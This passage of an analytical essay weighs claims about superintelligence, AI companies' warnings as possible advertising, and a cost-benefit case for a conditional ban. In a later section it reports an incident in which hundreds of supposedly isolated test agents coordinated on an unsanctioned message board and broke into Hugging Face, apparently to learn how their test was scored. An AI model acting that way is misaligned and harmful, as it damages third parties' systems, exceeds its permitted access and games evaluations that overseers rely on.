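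Brock also criticises definitions based on money. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock points out that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers the price of the work. That is right, though the lawyers presumably wanted to settle what the companies owed each other, not define intelligence. OpenAI's newer description of superintelligence, as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them, is much closer to the subject. But nobody has said how to test it, whereas accountants can check profits.

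Log-perplexity has the same fault as profit. It is a real quantity with a true zero, and halving it halves the bits needed to store a text with the model's help. But it measures prediction error, and it doesn't put people and models on the same scale. OpenAI compares it to IQ, which is a poor comparison if Brock is right that IQ is only a ranking.

Pachocki had already conceded a good deal to the critics in "An Alien Mind", where he writes that the intelligence of these systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that it becomes harder to tell how capable they are as they surpass people in more respects. This is close to Kevin Kelly's position in 2017. But Pachocki concludes that AI only has to exceed enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous. A government can act on that without a theory of intelligence, because it can test whether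 a model can break into a bank. This doesn't make superintelligence a clearer concept, though, since "enough" is at least as vague as "nearly all".

The companies have not answered the coherence claim by adopting superintelligence as a goal. Bostrom's definition, read as a ranking on each of many tasks, is still the better answer, and it would be just as good if no company were trying to build superintelligence.

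### Warnings as advertising

The motive claim is another explanation of why companies announce the goal. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to respond to evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies instead defend themselves by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

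A warning can help sell a product, because an executive who says that the product might escape human control is also saying that it is extraordinarily capable. Customers and investors can believe the claim about capability and leave the danger to somebody else. The company looks responsible for having raised the subject, and lawmakers who spend their time on a future catastrophe have less time for the products already on sale.

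Emily Bender made the point about capability to the BBC in 2026, calling such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). When news agencies reported that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development, the technology writer Karl Bode called the coverage "a lot of free marketing". He wrote in *Selling You The End Of The World* that Anthropic's post mostly discussed software that can now build other software, which he thought was interesting but no reason to prepare for disaster.

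OpenAI's policy requests are consistent with the part of the claim about regulation. Like the company's 2023 post on governance, *AI progress and recommendations* treats superintelligence separately from existing products. It asks for minimal additional regulation of nearly all uses of AI with about today's capabilities, and for no patchwork of fifty state laws. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please, a newsletter that favours rapid technological progress, says that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer.

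So a company with no prospect of building superintelligence might still announce the goal and warn about it, which raises the figure of 0.6 in the calculation. If hype made the announcement just as likely whether or not superintelligence was near, both probabilities would be 0.9 and the estimate would stay at 20%, not fall below it. The claim about motives can cancel the evidence from an announcement, but it doesn't show that the announcement is false. Cigarette companies had a strong interest in denying that smoking was dangerous, and people learned of the danger by studying smokers. Samrat X and Sharma say much the same about the heads of AI companies, who may be trying to fool everyone about a danger that is nevertheless real.

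Anyone who claims that the warnings are advertising also has to explain why companies make proposals that would restrain them, since an advertisement should do the company little harm. Amodei asked for a law that could block his own company's training, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI showed competitors its progress by publishing its log-perplexity.

Warnings have also become riskier for AI companies. Fortune (2026) notes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, data centres were not yet a political issue and he had no public backlash to draw on. It uses this to explain why Coxon's resignation attracted so much more attention. By September 2026, a company that warned people its product might kill them was also warning neighbours who could object to its next data centre. Coxon no longer had an AI company's product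 to promote. Leaving isn't always a sacrifice, however. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded SSI, which investors soon valued in the billions.

Critics can answer much of this. A limit that applies to every company benefits whichever one is ahead, as Karpf noted about Anthropic, and OpenAI's limit has no number yet, so it doesn't constrain anyone. Asking Congress for a strict law carries little risk while Congress seems unlikely to pass one. Even the six-week delay might be ordinary prudence, since a company with poorly guarded model weights would want to secure them before training a more valuable model.

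These replies are fair to the proposals but less convincing about the delay. Many companies fix their security while they keep working, and Anthropic said that no incident had forced it to stop. The claim about motive could also become impossible to refute if critics count a warning as advertising, silence as a cover-up, and restraint as a trick to hold back rivals. A more useful version would name in advance something that a company interested only in hype would not do, such as supporting a binding limit low enough to stop its own next model. No developer had done that by the end of November 2026.

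### What a conditional ban needs

The calls for prohibition are evidence separate from the industry's own claims, since most of the people who signed the October 2025 statement have no AI to sell. But these calls don't show that superintelligence is feasible, because people sometimes prohibit things that are impossible. English law, for example, punished witchcraft with death for more than 150 years.

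But people can reasonably restrict a technology without proof that it will work. In 1939 Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to know what Fermi thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. The story appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. It suits that argument because Fermi went on to build the first nuclear reactor after thinking a chain reaction unlikely.

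A simple comparison of costs shows how high the chance has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that developers will succeed in building superintelligence if nobody stops them, and $q$ the probability that success under present conditions ends in catastrophe. Let $D$ be the damage from a catastrophe, $B$ the benefit if all goes well, and $E$ the cost of enforcing a ban on superintelligence alone. The ban is worth having if

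$$p\,\bigl[\,qD-(1-q)B\,\bigr]>E$$

With illustrative values of 0.1 for $q$, 100 for $D$, 5 for $B$ and 0.1 for $E$, the bracket comes to 5.5, so the ban is worth having if $p$ is above about 2%. Somebody who is 95% sure that superintelligence is impossible in the relevant period should still support it. If $B is 20 instead, the bracket is negative, and the ban is a mistake however feasible superintelligence is. The disagreement over a narrow ban is therefore mainly about the danger and benefits of superintelligence, and less about its feasibility than critics of superintelligence often suppose. $B$ should be smaller for a conditional ban, which ends when developers can show that the technology is safe, because it gives up less of the benefit than a permanent ban.

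The companies' pursuit of superintelligence matters here because $p$ is close to zero if nobody is trying to build it, whatever the laws of physics allow. But trying is not enough, since the inventor with the perpetual-motion machine is also trying, and no government needs a law against such machines. For superintelligence, the record of technical results raises $p$ above a percent or two. Coxon put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly. If superintelligence would be the cause, a 10% chance of extinction implies that $p$ is at least 10%, and probably a good deal higher.

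The comparison covers only a narrow ban. The treaty designed at MIRI and the Sanders bill would also halt ordinary frontier models. That loss doesn't shrink as $p$ shrinks, so supporters of either proposal need to show much more about feasibility.

### Harm from the pursuit itself

Critics can accept that companies are seriously pursuing superintelligence and still think the goal is confused or out of reach. On this view, the pursuit matters because of its effects along the way, just as alchemists who heated mercury breathed its fumes whether or not lead could become gold.

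Newport's example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

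Newport blames the goal. He argues that OpenAI took the kind of AI agent that millions of programmers use without much trouble, removed its restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment, because it was desperate to do well on a test it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He says people who think the fate of humanity depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do while running it.

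The explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from other explanations. Newport himself mentions that OpenAI might have wanted a good score because it was interested in selling shares to the public. One of his readers replied that developers have to test agents that work for long periods without supervision, since rivals and criminals will use such agents anyway. That argument supports running the test, but not running it where the agents could reach somebody else's computers.

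The example also fits badly with Newport's view of the technology. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from these companies. It is hard to describe seven hundred programs cooperating on a break-in nobody asked for as a common tool with its restrictions removed, even though they are not a superintelligence. Pachocki drew a different lesson from the attack. The agents did not try to deceive people into helping them, but they crossed other boundaries, which went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

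Still, Newport's position is more robust than the older criticisms, because neither an announcement nor a change of definition can refute it. It also leads him to call for governments to intervene at OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that this would not stall AI in general, since the systems that predict protein structures and drive cars have little to do with large language models. People who think superintelligence is a fairy tale can therefore agree with those who expect it within five years that these companies need outside control.

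They would disagree about when to relax it. Newport would be satisfied if the companies followed sensible safety rules in their research and focused on useful products. That would prevent another Hugging Face incident, but if he is wrong about feasibility, it would also let the companies keep working towards a system that ordinary safety rules might not contain.
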